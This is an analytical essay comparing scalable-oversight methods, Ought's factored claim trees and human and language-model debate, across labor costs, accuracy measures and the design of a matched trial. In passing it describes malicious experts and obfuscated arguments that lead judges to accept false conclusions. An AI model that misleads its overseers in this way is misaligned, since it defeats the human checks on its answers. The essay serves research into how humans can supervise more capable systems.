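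A tree of depth d in which every node has b branches contains (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1) nodes, while a path from top to bottom contains d + 1. Judges don't rate the quotes at the bottom, which need no further support, but the number of steps they rate grows just as fast. The last column of this table is calculated from Ought's minimum of four ratings per step, with nobody rating two steps of the same tree.

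| Depth | Nodes in the whole tree | Steps to judge | Nodes on one path | People needed for the whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 40 | 13 | 4 | 52 |
| 4 | 121 | 40 | 5 | 160 |
| 5 | 364 | 121 | 6 | 484 |

Ought had about 60 participants in 2019, enough to fill a tree of depth 3 on these terms but not one of depth 4. The number of people needed is a bigger obstacle than the hours. If a rating took two minutes, the 484 people for a depth-5 tree would work for only 16 hours in total.

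Beth Barnes described the same difficulty in an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research. She said that a 30-node tree requires 30 people if none of them can be allowed to know the whole context, whereas a debate requires two debaters and a judge. This was one of her reasons for thinking that debate is easier to study with human participants.

Trees in the 2019 game could grow even faster, because each judge could ask six questions. If every judge did so, 42 subquestions would fill only two levels (6 + 36). Ought reported the same number for the tree that never finished, though that tree may have been narrower and deeper. At depth 5 the rules allowed 9,330 subquestions, which is why the later version, Most Interesting Branch, followed only one path.

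### What a single path can miss

Barnes describes a debate as one expert having a whole tree of argument in mind while a second expert searches it for a flaw. If the second expert leads the judge to the weakest point and that point holds, the judge has reason to trust the rest of the tree without seeing it.

If one of the 243 quotes in the depth-5 tree fails to support its claim, a judge who chose branches at random would have a 0.4% chance of reaching that quote, and would have to check 122 quotes for an even chance of finding it. An expert who knows where the flaw is can lead the judge there in five choices.

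If the honest expert picks the right branch with probability r at each of the five steps, she reaches the flaw with probability r⁵. That is 95% for r = 0.99, 59% for r = 0.9 and 33% for r = 0.8. With an obfuscated argument, where neither expert knows which branch contains the flaw, r falls to one third and she does no better than the judge who guesses.

A wrong choice wastes the debate and can also mislead the judge, who finds a quote at the end of the path that does support its claim and may take this as evidence for the false conclusion at the top. Barnes accepted that a single transcript should not convince anyone by itself. The judge also has to assume that the experts challenged whatever deserved a challenge. Judges who check every step don't have to assume this, but they can still overlook the flaw or wrongly reject a sound step.

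Letting the judge choose the path would not help, because the judge has not seen the rest of the tree and would be guessing. Barnes and her colleagues therefore let the experts choose, with a small deduction from their score each time. An honest expert who knows about a flaw can accept several deductions, since she regains the points when she wins. A malicious expert who keeps attacking a sound argument loses points without ever finding a flaw that would let him win. Without the deduction, he could steer every debate towards a trivial question that ends in a draw, and Barnes worried about this as much as about his winning.

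Following one path saves the judges more time than the experts, because the experts still have to know the other 358 nodes well enough to decide that none of them is a better place to attack. The large debate trials did not measure this saving, since their experts wrote free text instead of working down a tree.

### The cost of one decision

The human-hours for one root decision are

H = (s × k × m) / 60 + E,

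where s is the number of steps, k the number of judgments per step, m the minutes per judgment and E the experts' working hours. For the film-review trees, s averaged 4.2 and k about 7.5, which gives about 32 ratings per depth-2 tree. Ought did not publish how long a rating took, or how long the experts spent on a tree.

The table assumes two minutes per rating, which seems reasonable for reading up to 600 characters and writing a sentence or two of explanation. It also assumes the two experts spent an hour and a half on each depth-2 tree, and the same time per step on the larger ones.

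| Procedure | Judgments | Minutes per judgment | Judges' hours | Experts' hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-2 claim tree, as Ought ran it | 32 | 2 (assumed) | 1.1 | 1.5 (assumed) | 2.6 |
| Depth-2 claim tree, four ratings per step | 17 | 2 (assumed) | 0.6 | 1.5 (assumed) | 2.1 |
| Whole depth-5 tree, four ratings per step | 484 | 2 (assumed) | 16 | 43 (assumed) | 59 |
| One path at depth 5, four ratings per step | 20 | 2 (assumed) | 0.7 | 1.8 (assumed) | 2.5 |
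| Debate between people, 2023 | 1 | not known | not known | not known | about 2 (estimate) |
| Debate between language models, 2024 | 1 | about 9 (derived) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

The estimate for 2023 comes from Julian Michael, who wrote in an online discussion that each human debate probably took around two person-hours. At that rate, the 154 debates took about 300 person-hours. A depth-2 claim tree would have taken 2.0 hours if a rating took one minute and 4.2 hours if it took five, so neither method clearly takes less time at this size. At depth 5, the whole tree takes so much longer than one path that no plausible choice of m would make up the difference.

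Michael's figure also depends on how the experimenters organised the reading. A story takes about half an hour to read, so two experts need an hour between them before they can start arguing. Michael and colleagues usually had two or three people read each story and then debate several questions about it before different judges. There were nearly three human debates per story on average, so the reading took roughly 20 person-minutes per debate. If a story were used for only one debate, that debate might take another 40 person-minutes.

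*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports more than 1,000 hours of judging and 6,476 judgments. If the hours cover all the judgments, each took a little over nine minutes on average. That average includes both quick guesses made without a transcript and long interactive debates, so the time for a typical static debate could be somewhat different.

Language models wrote all the experts' arguments in that trial, so writing them took no human-hours. Each debate had two experts, three rounds and 16 drafts of each argument, for a total of 96 drafts. The program generated three candidates for every draft to get enough of the right length.

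The split of hours between judges and experts matters more than the total, because the human experts stand in for AI systems. If the goal is to save human overseers' time, nine minutes of judging with a lot of computation is better than an hour of judging with little computation. On the assumptions above, Ought's trees needed about seven times as much judging per decision as the 2024 debates. Assuming also that the three participants in a 2023 debate worked for equal lengths of time, its judge spent 40 minutes.

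Ought's divided arguments (depth-2 trees) also received more ratings than its whole ones (depth-1 trees), about 32 each compared with about seven. The extra ratings may explain some of the depth-2 trees' slight advantage. Collecting about 32 ratings for each depth-1 tree too would have made the test equal.

### Overhead ratios for Mosaic and Relay

For Mosaic, Ought estimated that a group needed at least one to two hours, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for one reader. The overhead is therefore between 6 times (60 minutes to 10) and 24 times (120 to 5). If the questions that took one person longest also took the group longest, the ratio is about 12 throughout. All of these ratios are lower bounds.

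Ought did not specify whether the one to two hours were working time or elapsed time. If eight people shared the second session's five questions, an average of 1.6 people worked on each. One to two hours of elapsed time would then be 1.6 to 3.2 human-hours, and the overhead would be at least 10 to 38 times.

In a simple model, the ratio depends heavily on the length of a turn. Suppose a task needs W minutes of useful work, each turn lasts T minutes, and a participant spends c minutes of every turn reading in and writing up. The group then needs W × T/(T − c) minutes. If reading in and writing up were the only overhead, a ratio of 12 with 90-second turns would mean that participants had only 7.5 seconds of each turn for the problem itself.

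With four-minute turns and the same 82.5 seconds spent reading in and writing up, the overhead would fall to about 1.5 times. Participants would probably read more if they had longer, so this estimate is too optimistic. But it shows why a ratio that Ought observed with 90-second turns is a poor guide to groups with longer ones. The ratio also comes from factored generation by people who were still learning, and judging an expert's answer may take less work than generating one.

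Relay's figures do not support an overhead ratio, although one can be calculated. Four solutions in 47 hours average almost 12 hours each, about 8 to 35 times the organisers' estimate of 20 to 90 minutes for one person.

Most of the 47 hours went into the 36 problems that nobody had solved when the experiment stopped. Some might have needed only one more turn, and these players might never have solved others, however many took part. Attributing all 47 hours to the four solved problems therefore counts time spent on unsolved problems as time needed to solve those four.

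Leaving out the unfinished work creates the opposite error. The three players who solved Prize Strings took at most 30 minutes, or between a third and one and a half times the estimated solo time. Counting only their time would make Relay seem to add almost no time, because the problems that players solved quickly were probably the easy ones. The same experiment can therefore seem to have an overhead of 0.3 or 35, depending on which hours one counts. One could instead compare the share of problems solved by chains of players with the share solved by similar people working alone in the same number of hours. This would count the failures on both sides without requiring an estimate of how long the unsolved problems would have taken.

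### Time limits, budgets and reading limits

The experimenters also limited judges' resources in different ways. Mosaic limited each turn to 90 seconds. If everyone in the 364-node tree used a full turn, the group would work for about nine hours in total, though no one would work for more than 90 seconds. Six people on a single path would work for nine minutes in total.

A total budget limits the whole group's time. Ten minutes shared among a question and all its subquestions allows six full turns of 90 seconds, however deep or wide the tree is. Participants who want to reach the fifth level must leave nearly every branch unopened, much as debaters do. A failure under a total budget may mean they opened the wrong branches, while a failure under a per-turn limit may mean each piece was too large for 90 seconds. Ought's later reading limits did not cap the hours of either one person or the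 group.

The debate trials set their limits on the judge. In the first 2022 trial, judges had 90 seconds for a whole story, whereas Mosaic's 90-second limit applied to one small question. In the 2023 trial, judges had unlimited time to think but lost 0.05 points for each extra round.

Michael and colleagues set this penalty so that a judge who was 90% confident would gain by continuing if another round raised that confidence by only two percentage points. They paid judges by the hour whatever their score, so a judge had no financial reason to hurry. Even so, a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong had ended after one round. They suspected that the time and effort of judging another round also put judges off continuing, which their scoring rule had not taken into account. Waiting may have put them off too, since participants could take their turns whenever they liked. In one published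 debate, a judge apologises for having misread the arguments the week before.

Even Ought's unfinished tree may not have used much labour. If each of its 195 assignments took ten minutes (again an assumption), the total was about 33 hours, less than a quarter of what Ought's participants were working each week by October 2019. More staff would not necessarily have finished the tree sooner, because a judge had to wait for the answers to the subquestions before deciding.

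### One long judgment, several short ones or more practice

An experimenter with 12 hours of judging time and 12 questions could give each question to one person for an hour. Six people could instead spend ten minutes each on every question and vote. Or one person could practise for ten hours and then spend ten minutes on each question. All three options use 12 hours of labour, but their results could differ a great deal.

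There is little direct evidence on how well one person judges when given a long time. OpenAI's early physics debates remained unreliable even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them, but the questions were hard and the rules were still changing. Longer arguments didn't clearly help either in a preliminary experiment that Khan and colleagues reported in 2024, which compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350. Accuracy with static debate stayed between 86% and 92% in all their experiments with GPT-4 models, so tripling the length can't have made a large difference.

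The case for several short judgments is stronger. Khan and colleagues pooled different judges' decisions on the same question by adding up their confidence in each answer. This raised accuracy in debate from 88% for single judges to between 95% and 98%. Six judgments of about nine minutes each take just under an hour in total, so on these questions six judges would probably be a better use of an hour than one.

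The size of the gain is uncertain because the test had only 47 questions. At that size, 98% accuracy means about one wrong answer, and 95% means two or three. Khan and colleagues also tried four ways of combining the votes and found that those using confidence worked best. They did not know whether pooling mainly corrected judges' mistakes or made up for honest experts who had argued badly in some debates. If bad arguing was the main problem, showing several judges the same poor debate would help less.

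Practice takes many human-hours at first, but those hours can be spread over many later decisions. Only 953 of the 6,476 judgments in the 2024 trial belonged to the final test. Another 2,362 came from five weeks of earlier, smaller experiments in which Khan and colleagues changed the models, instructions and word limits. Separate experiments on guessing without a transcript and on weaker debaters used 999 more. That leaves 2,162, many of which presumably came from training the original 30 judges.

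If the preliminary experiments and this remainder both count as preparation, there were almost five preparatory judgments for every one in the test. At nine minutes each, they add about three quarters of an hour to each test judgment, which itself took nine minutes. An organisation that then used the same judges for 100,000 decisions could ignore the preparation time, but it would be nearly all the time spent if only 50 decisions were needed.

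Participants in the 2023 trial also got a lot of practice. They learned the correct answer after each debate, filled in a survey about what had gone wrong, and met regularly to discuss mistakes. They already had a lot of experience with human debates when the regular meetings began, so they mostly discussed consultancy and AI experts. For example, they advised one another to ask consultants to extend particular quotes, and to present consultants with the rival answer's version of the story. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, stopped giving feedback after the initial training so that judges would not keep improving during the test.

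Neither trial had a comparison group of unpractised judges, so it is unclear how much this training improved accuracy. Because of the training, the figure of two hours for a human debate in 2023 applies to debates between experienced people. The project took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results.

Ought's labour in 2019 went into a different kind of practice. More than 60 people worked a total of 150 hours a week, or about two and a half hours each. This was enough labour for a large trial. At Michael's two hours per debate, about two weeks of it would have covered all 154 human debates in the 2023 trial, and seven weeks would have exceeded the 1,000 hours of judging in 2024.

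Ought lacked a settled method for using that labour. Participants were still inventing strategies, one of which Ought listed as version 0.3, and the rules were still changing, so Ought mostly learned from these hours what did not work. Ought did not publish the number of finished trees, but even if it had, dividing the hours by that number would measure the labour of developing the game rather than the labour of using it to reach a decision.

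## Why the scores do not compare, and how both methods could be tested together

Judges in Michael and colleagues' debates between people chose the right answer 84% of the time, and Ought reported 69% accuracy for claim trees of depth 2. The two percentages measure different things, so the 15-point gap does not show that debate is more accurate. Some of the differences in what they measure favor debate, and others favor the claim trees.

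### Labelling one claim and choosing between two answers

A debate judge knows that one of two answers is right and only has to decide which. Ought's method had to label each claim true or false separately, and its judges trusted arguments even for false claims. Suppose such a judge reads an argument for each of two answers, and gives the true one an 80% chance of being right and the false one 70%. She would choose correctly between them, but if she labeled each one separately and accepted anything above 50%, she would accept both and get one wrong.

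Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to model such judgments, gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. The estimate assumes that the persuasiveness of arguments follows a bell curve, and that arguments for true claims are on average d standard deviations more persuasive than arguments for false ones. A judge who labels single claims with the best possible cut-off is right with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A judge who picks the more persuasive of two arguments is right with probability Φ(d/√2). An accuracy of 69% on single claims implies that d is about 1, and the same judge would get about 76% of two-answer choices right. On these assumptions, the form of the question explains roughly half of the 15-point gap. The assumptions are crude because a weakest-link verdict on a whole tree does not behave like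 one person's impression of one argument.

Ought prioritised precision over accuracy. In a debate between one true and one false answer, accuracy, precision and recall are equal, because a judge who is right accepts the true answer and rejects the false one, and a judge who is wrong does the reverse.

| Measure | Depth-2 claim trees | Debates between people, 2023 | Rejecting every claim in Ought's data |
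|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 84% | 51% |
| Precision | 91% | 84% | undefined |
| Recall | 42% | 84% | 0% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.34 |

Claim trees have higher precision but much lower recall, and their 91% precision is based on only 11 accepted claims. Someone could argue for either method by citing only the measure that favors it.

The last row gives macro-F1, the measure used in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where the judge labels a single proposed answer right or wrong, a task similar to the one in Ought's experiment. The F1 score for a label is 2c/(2c + e), where c is the number of times the judge used the label correctly and e is the number of errors involving it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two labels' F1 scores. The paper reports macro-F1 instead of accuracy because accuracy rewards judges who give the same verdict every time. Calculated from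 Ought's counts, macro-F1 is 0.42 at depth 0, 0.61 at depth 1 and 0.67 at depth 2. These scores distinguish more clearly than accuracy (55%, 65% and 69%) between the judges who had evidence and those who were guessing.

Debate judges could also aim for precision by giving a verdict only when they are confident. When Carro and colleagues pooled their debate judges and kept only judgments made with at least 75% confidence, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85% increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left 27.6% of the judgments. Confidence was a weaker guide in the 2023 debates, since judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time.

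### Pooled verdicts, fitted rules and different experts

Each of Ought's depth-2 verdicts combined about 32 ratings, while the 84% is an average over individual judges. Khan and colleagues' debate judges were right 88% of the time individually and at least 95% of the time when pooled, so comparing pooled verdicts from both methods would probably favour debate more.

Ought also fitted its percentile and threshold to the data. With the more natural 25th percentile and 50% threshold, the gap grows from 15 points to 25. These corrections can't be added up, because nobody knows how a fixed rule would have performed on two-answer questions, or how well one person's ratings would have performed without pooling.

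The questions differed too. Michael and colleagues' judges began with almost no opinion, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. After each debate, the experts rated whether the official answer was correct. They called it arguable 10% of the time and doubtful or wrong 3% of the time, from which Michael and colleagues estimated that the best achievable score was about 92.5%. Debate therefore covered 34 of the 42.5 percentage points between guessing and that score. Ought had no such estimate for its film reviews, where doubtful labels may explain several of the errors.

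Most of the 2023 experts had at least a year of experience in competitive debating, while Ought's own employees wrote the claim trees.

### Depth 1 against depth 2

Ought's own data provide the closest thing to a direct test of dividing the work. At depth 1, one person judged a whole short argument, while at depth 2, several people each judged part of a longer argument for the same claim. Both depths used the same reviews, claims and pool of judges, which removes most of the differences described above. Accuracy was 65% at depth 1 and 69% at depth 2, a difference of about two claims.

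With 49 claims, the experiment could easily have missed a large effect. If only one of the two versions led to the right verdict on 30% of the claims, Ought would have needed a true gap of about 21 percentage points to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. The result therefore does not rule out that dividing the work is much better, or much worse, than leaving it whole.

Depth 2 also had more text, probably more quotes, and more ratings per tree. If dividing an argument did no harm, one might expect depth 2 to do better because of these advantages. It did not, which hints that the division did some harm. The evidence is weak because there were so few claims, and the weakest-link rule also penalized larger trees more.

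A more basic difficulty is that Ought changed two things at once. The depth-2 version added subclaims, which explain how the quotes bear on the root claim, and divided the reading among several people. A third version, in which one person reads the entire depth-2 tree and rates the root claim, could separate the effects of these changes. Comparing these readers with the depth-1 judges would show whether the longer argument helped, and comparing them with the isolated judges would show whether dividing it hurt.

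Anyone could still run this test, because Ought published the trees. With seven new readers per tree and four minutes per reading, the 49 trees would take about 23 hours of reading. Forty-nine trees are too few for a conclusive result, but the readers' explanations might show whether they noticed gaps that the isolated judges missed.

### Frameworks for comparing methods

Researchers have built several frameworks for comparing solutions to the general problem of scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that can do more than their supervisors. The most widely used is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. It uses an AI model that is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The first group answers questions with the model's help, and a method succeeds to the extent that it brings their answers closer to the second group's, which serve as the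 answer key.

Michael and colleagues describe their trial as a variant of sandwiching with human experts in place of the model. Ought's film-review experiment fits the same pattern, with the expert's opinion as the answer key. Sandwiching does not specify what kind of help the judges get, so the same questions could be used to test both debate and factored evaluation. A sandwiching trial also needs to measure how well the judges do alone and how well people do with full access, as reference points.

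Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models for every role and replaced the more knowledgeable group with fixed answer keys. They compared debate, consultancy and direct answering on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini Pro 1.5 supplied the arguments, and four models of varying strength served as judges.

Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it did not always beat direct answering. When the experts had an article that the judge could not see, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though giving the judge the article helped more. On questions about mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself.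 A trial with consultancy as its only baseline would not have shown this. Kenton and colleagues mention iterated amplification only as something to test in future.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to compare. A judge who believes whatever a model says will be very accurate if the model happens to be honest, although this amounts to no oversight at all. They propose measuring how much an expert gains by telling the truth:

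agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the judge's probability for the correct answer when the expert argues for it, and p(false) is the judge's probability for the wrong answer when the expert argues for that. If a judge believes a truthful expert with probability 0.8 and a liar with probability 0.6, the difference is log(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29.

The measure suits claim trees well because it requires only a score for each argument and no assumption about how often experts lie. However, it does not make the 69% and 84% figures comparable. If we count accepted and rejected answers instead of taking logarithms, and half of the arguments are for true answers, the measure is just twice the accuracy minus one.

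Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues scored the methods with a version of this measure based on squared errors, in a demonstration on 100 school mathematics problems. Only the experts could use a calculator. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, an unaided judge 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. The researchers list amplification among the proposals that a benchmark should cover, but they tested only debate, consultancy, an unaided judge and a judge who read a single one-sided argument.

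Later frameworks have also left out factored evaluation. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measures how oversight changes with the strength of each side in four games, including debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a discussion in which the experts try to reach the truth together.

The most similar work is *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), which ranks models on problems too hard for anyone to check from end to end. Its judges decide only whether one specific, falsifiable claim holds, partly to reduce the influence of style. This is much like judging one step of a claim tree. However, the benchmark uses the verdicts to rank models and does not combine them to decide whether a long argument is sound, which is where Ought's method had the most trouble.

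### Elicit's debate study

In 2024, Elicit, the company that grew out of Ought, tested debate instead of factored evaluation. Charlie George reported the results in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on subjects such as chemistry, law and history. Another model picked the most plausible wrong answer to each question. One copy of GPT-4o then argued for the correct answer and another for the wrong one, over three turns.

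George's main innovation was to train the judges. He fine-tuned each judge on 500 finished debates together with the correct answers, and fine-tuned a "blind" copy on the same questions and answers without the debates. On 1,000 new questions they scored as follows:

| Judge | Blind | With debates | With the best of four drafts of each argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 73.2% | 75.2% |
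| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 79.3% | 79.8% |

The blind judge is a better control than an untrained one, because it has had the same chance to learn what correct answers tend to look like. Untrained GPT-3.5 did worse with debates than the blind judge did without them. Training on debates between models of very different skill also failed, and George suspected that the judge had learned to ignore the arguments. This suggests that whether a method appears to work can depend on the judges' training, so a fair trial would have to train judges equally well in each method.

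### A matched trial

The easiest way to make the two methods' scores comparable is to have factored evaluation choose between two answers, as debate does. For each question, the honest expert builds a claim tree for the correct answer and the malicious expert builds one for the wrong answer. Each also rebuts the other's tree, using both quotes and their own words, as Ought recommended after its experiment. Several people rate every step. A tree's score is the median rating of its weakest step, and the answer with the higher-scoring tree wins.

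If the weakest step has a median rating of 60% in one answer's tree and 40% in the other's, the answer with 60% wins, even if the judges were generous or harsh throughout. This comparison doesn't require fitting a threshold, one of the two settings that made Ought's results unstable. The trees should have the same number of steps, because a larger tree has more chances to contain a low rating.

QuALITY would be a reasonable source of questions, since most of the debate trials have used it and its stories are long enough to withhold from a judge. The answer key has to be independent of the judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that formal analyses of debate define correctness by human judgment, but a trial that did the same could never show that the judges were wrong.

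Suppose each arm of the trial gets three human-hours per question, two for the experts and one for the judges. Each expert has half an hour to read the story and half an hour to write.

| Arm | Experts | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, single judge | Two, for an hour each | One, for an hour, who can ask questions |
| Debate, ensemble | Two, for an hour each | Six, who read the finished debate for ten minutes each and vote |
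| Stepwise evaluation | Two, for an hour each, building one four-step tree per answer | Twenty-four, who each rate one step for two and a half minutes |
| Consultancy | One, for up to two hours | One, for an hour, who can ask questions |
| Whole-tree reading (optional) | None, as it reuses the trees above | Six, who read both trees for ten minutes each and vote |

The most informative comparison is between the ensemble of debate judges and stepwise evaluation, because both pool several people's judgments. In the optional arm, six people read whole trees, a condition missing from Ought's experiment. If they do better than the 24 people who each saw one step, isolating the steps made the evaluation worse. If both groups do worse than the ensemble of debate judges, the problem is probably the tree format.

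Judges shouldn't all get the same amount to read, since reading less is the point of stepwise evaluation. But the total allowance of quotes per question should be equal across arms, or one group will have better evidence. The same pool of experts should work in every arm, taking honest and malicious roles equally often, and nobody should see the same question twice. With the optional arm, each question needs 38 judges. That is fewer people than Ought had in 2019, although questions that share a story would need more to avoid contamination.

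The experimenters should choose the scoring rules using separate practice questions, then fix them before collecting any test data. They would have to specify how to combine ratings and votes, how to handle ties and which comparison matters most. Accuracy can be the main measure, but they should also report precision among confident verdicts. For consultancy, they should report results for honest and malicious experts separately.

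A joint test also needs a rule for scoring questions that a method doesn't finish. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares methods only on questions that every method completed. This did little harm there, because fewer than 5% of questions dropped out, but it would hide the main weakness of a method whose trees sometimes never finish. Instead, a question on which an arm runs out of time could count as half right, the average score for guessing.

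The same study tested whether consultancy is a weak comparison for debate because the judge hears only one expert. It gave the judge two independent consultants on programming problems. The second consultant made no significant difference with one pair of models (p = 0.24), and the judge did worse with the other pair (p = 0.003). A second consultant who argues for the same answer adds persuasion but does not check the answer independently.

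### How many questions it would take

Suppose one arm is right 84% of the time and another 74%, as in Michael and colleagues' trial. A trial that gave each arm its own questions would need about 260 per arm, or 520 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Putting the same questions through both arms is more efficient. What matters then is D, the share of questions that exactly one of the two arms gets right. The number needed to detect a 10-point difference is

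n = (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − 0.1²))² / 0.1².

| D | Example | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | One arm alone is right on 15%, the other alone on 5% | 155 |
| 30% | 20% and 10% | 235 |
| 34% | 22% and 12%, as expected if the arms' mistakes are unrelated | 260 |

Nobody knows what D would be for debate and factored evaluation, so it would be prudent to plan for 260 questions. If the questions were harder, so that the two arms were right 70% and 60% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, the trial would need about 360. With accuracies of 84% and 74%, testing three comparisons with a strict correction would raise the number from 260 to about 350. Questions about the same story provide less information than questions about different stories. If each story supplied three questions whose results had a correlation of 0.1, the trial would need a fifth more questions.

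Each question would take three hours in each of the four main arms, plus one hour for the whole-tree readers, so 260 questions would take 3,380 human-hours. Ought's participants were working about 150 hours a week in late 2019, so they could have done it in about 23 weeks, not counting training.

Existing trials had very different chances of detecting a 10-point advantage for debate over consultancy. The last column assumes accuracies near those observed and treats all sessions as independent.

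| Trial | Debate sessions | Consultancy sessions | Chance of detecting a true 10-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 154 | 96 | 49% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 448 | 448 | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | 92 | 80 | 26% |

The true chance in Rahman and colleagues' trial was somewhat lower, because each participant completed several sessions (8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies on average). Carro and colleagues chose the size of their study to answer a different question, whether the effect of each procedure depends on judges' prior beliefs. Their failure to find a clear difference between debate and consultancy is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

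### Equal budgets and methods that scale differently

A critic could object that equal budgets favour whichever method scales worse. Three hours is enough to check every step of two small trees, so the trial would test stepwise evaluation only at a size where checking every step is still manageable. Deeper trees would soon exceed any such budget, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) argues for this reason that a good debate protocol should avoid checking most of the tree.

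Supporters of factored evaluation could make the opposite complaint, that three hours is too little to show what the method can do. A single debate judge may gain little from a fourth or fifth hour, while a larger tree can use any number of people.

Both complaints are reasonable, and the best answer is to measure accuracy at several time budgets. Suppose, for illustration, that debate reached 80%, 84% and 85% accuracy with 1.5, 3 and 6 hours per question, while stepwise evaluation reached 65%, 78% and 88%. Debate would then be the better choice at three hours and stepwise evaluation at six, which a trial at a single budget could not show.

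*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out conditions for such a study, although it is about AI systems that do research. Under these conditions, the experimenters declare the budgets in advance, use the same tasks at every budget, fix the rules for stopping and retrying, and where possible keep graders from knowing the budget. Running just the ensemble of debate judges and stepwise evaluation on 260 questions, with budgets of 1.5, 3 and 6 hours per question, would take about 5,500 human-hours.

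The questions would have to get harder as well. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that longer debates were no better than shorter ones, but noted that their school mathematics problems may have been too simple to need more turns. Tests on a short story might likewise show no gain from extending either method. To find out how the methods scale, the experimenters would need texts of increasing length, from a one-page review to a book, with questions that depend on more and more of the text.

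At these prices, language models are a natural alternative to human judges, but they may not respond to the methods as people do. They do allow much larger trials. Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to models, which no group of human participants could match. Carro and colleagues gave the same kinds of debate to people and models. People's accuracy rose. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% when it judged without any instructions about what to believe, a change just short of significance, while GPT-5.2's rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Majority voting significantly improved people's accuracy but not the models', even with seven judges instead of three. Trials with models could help to find bugs in the rules and remove questions that are too easy, but learning which method helps people would still require human judges.
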